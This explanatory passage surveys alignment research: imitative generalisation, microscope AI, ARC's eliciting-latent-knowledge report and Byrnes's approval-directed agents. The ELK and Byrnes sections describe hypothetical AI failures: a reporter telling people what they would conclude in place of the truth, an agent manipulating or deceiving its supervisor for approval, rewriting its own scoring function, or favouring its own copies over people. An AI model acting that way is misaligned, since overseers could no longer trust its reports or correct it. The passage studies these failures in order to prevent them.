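Her example has two sets of dog photos. In the first set, D, every photo is labelled with the dog's breed, and all the huskies happen to be standing on snow. The second set, D′, has no labels and includes huskies on grass. The people available to label it know about dogs in general but don't know the breeds. An ordinary neural network trained on D might learn that a photo with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. That rule works perfectly on D but fails on the huskies on grass in D′.

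Imitative generalisation searches for a set of written instructions, z, that explains the labels and also makes sense to a person:

1. People compare candidate instructions and say which are more plausible. One model learns to predict these judgements.
2. People look at a photo alongside a candidate z and say how likely each label is if z is correct. Another model learns to predict their answers.
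3. A search uses the two models to find the z with the best combined score on D. As it reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of them and the models train on the results.
4. People receive the winning instructions and label some of the photos in D′. A model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The search looks for the z that maximises

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions, x is a photo from D, y is its label, and P(y | x, z) is the probability the person gives to that label after reading z. This is Bayes' rule with the person's judgement as the prior, which explains Christiano's name for the method.

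Suppose D contains 100 photos and the search compares three descriptions of a husky. The table converts each probability into a penalty in bits, so halving a probability adds one bit. The search picks the description with the lowest total penalty.

| Candidate z | Plausibility | Penalty for implausibility | Probability given to each correct label | Penalty for poor fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
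| A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 95% | 7.4 | 17.4 |
| Any dog in a photo with a white bottom half | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 95% | 7.4 | 27.3 |
| A small dog with short legs | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 50% | 100.0 | 110.0 |

The data rule out the third description but don't distinguish between the first two. The first is chosen because people find it more sensible, and someone who has read it will recognise a husky on grass.

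The models in this procedure only imitate people on cases like those in their training data. People judge how to generalise from snow to grass, where an ordinary network might go wrong. H gets help from a text that summarises what there is to learn from the data, instead of from a copy of the model as in imitative amplification.

### When the instructions are too large to read

A few sentences can describe a husky, but writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an enormous text. If that text, z, were a billion words long, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 33 working years to read it. The post suggests that amplification or debate could help people find the relevant parts. But this needs an aligned model that can read and use all of z, so the method meant to supply the knowledge amplification lacks would itself depend on amplification. A debate about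 such a long text could also run into obfuscated arguments.

Searching for a long text is also hard, because there is no gradient to follow from one sentence to another. People could propose instructions for a model to imitate, which would give the search better candidates.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words efficiently. Barnes imagined a blind person trying to recognise a dog in a photo by following written instructions. They would have to work through the photo pixel by pixel, calculating where the edges were. Sighted people can rely on their excellent vision for this task, but nobody has a similar instinct for how proteins fold.

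For this reason, z could be a neural network with notes explaining its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears." The blind person could then run the network and reason about ears, tails and fluffy coats without knowing how it detects them. But the search could falsely label a snow detector as a husky detector, and the result would fit D just as well. People would have to notice that the "husky detector" responds to snow and ignores ears and fur, and rate the notes as implausible.

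The post compares this with microscope AI, a proposal to train a model and study what it has learned, but never use it. Researchers at OpenAI learned a lot about dog breeds from examining image networks this way. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something people can understand, whereas microscope AI looks for it after training. Both depend on everything a network knows having a form that people can understand, which nobody has shown. The post calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

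### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021. Latent knowledge is what a model has learned but its outputs don't reveal. One reader later described Christiano's work on inaccessible information as a step towards ELK.

In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and one of its components, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. The video would look normal, but the predictor might represent the theft internally. Developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

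People can only train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter translates the predictor's information about what happened into words. Another predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers match whenever people understand what happened, so training may produce either reporter. Their answers differ in the case of the thief's picture, when people most need the truth. The second reporter is a more concrete example of the instrumental policy.

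ARC considered letting AI assistants help people understand more of these cases, as amplification would, but objected that training might find ways of understanding the world that people couldn't discover even with assistants. One reply in a later discussion was that recursive schemes might scale arbitrarily far in principle and are mostly limited by how capable the assistants are. This makes it hard to tell whether such a scheme just needs a lot of computation or has a limit that no amount of computation would remove.

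ELK moved the focus of Christiano's research from helping people reason to getting a model to report what it already knows. He still defined alignment the same way in his December 2021 interview with Filan. An honest reporter would be useful in amplification too, because H could ask it about things no tree of people could work out. But the ELK report posed a problem and invited solutions, and it didn't provide a training method to replace amplification.

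### Byrnes's approval-directed agents

Steven Byrnes doubted that imitators could learn as people do. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he argued that Christiano's idea of an agent that only does what its supervisor would approve of was worth keeping, but he rejected iterated amplification as a way to build one. He didn't expect iterated amplification to produce systems powerful enough either to cause the catastrophe he worries about or to prevent it.

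He started from a comparison that the AI safety researcher Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that tries to maximize the output of a function that scores its actions may change the function. One solution is to have the agent judge every plan by the current function. A plan to change the function then scores badly, because it doesn't achieve anything that the current function scores highly.

An agent might manipulate a person to get a high rating. The corresponding solution is to judge each plan by what the person would think of it now, because someone who hasn't been brainwashed will object to a plan to brainwash them. Christiano's Arthur worked on a similar principle.

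Demski saw two difficulties with this. An AI may consider billions or trillions of plans, in a form that people can't read, so it would need a learned substitute for the human supervisor, and the substitute might be wrong. The supervisor's knowledge also limits the AI. If the AI considers a plan that depends on physics nobody has discovered, even a perfect substitute for today's supervisor couldn't judge it.

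Byrnes thought that human pride showed how such an agent could work. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, and Hugh values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could easily trick him into giving it. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would say about it and immediately feels ashamed, which gives him a reason not to go through with it. Byrnes attributed this to an innate reward in the brain, and suggested that developers might build something like it into an AI that learns as brains do.

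Byrnes acknowledged that Alex might still deceive Hugh if Alex had stronger reasons to do so. Alex's pride also depends on what he believes Hugh values, which may differ from what Hugh actually values. A developer would want the AI to have an accurate idea of its supervisor and to care about that supervisor's approval more than almost anything else, but Byrnes didn't say how to achieve either.

One commenter questioned the limits of the supervisor's knowledge. The commenter argued that exceptionally able people often go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and much less often into philosophy or long-term strategy, where approval is a poor guide to quality. If people haven't solved this problem, they can't serve as proof that an AI could. The commenter also asked what would correct an imagined supervisor whose approval had drifted away from what was good. Another commenter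 worried that an AI might come to value the approval of other copies of itself over that of people.

Byrnes replied that he was interested in what a brain can do, even if only a few people sometimes do it. Some people act as they think a good person would even when they are sure nobody will find out, or when those they love will despise them for it. He wanted to understand how this works before designing anything. He wrote that he didn't know whether it could lead to a safe AI or solve either of Demski's problems, and that he had no plan for alignment.
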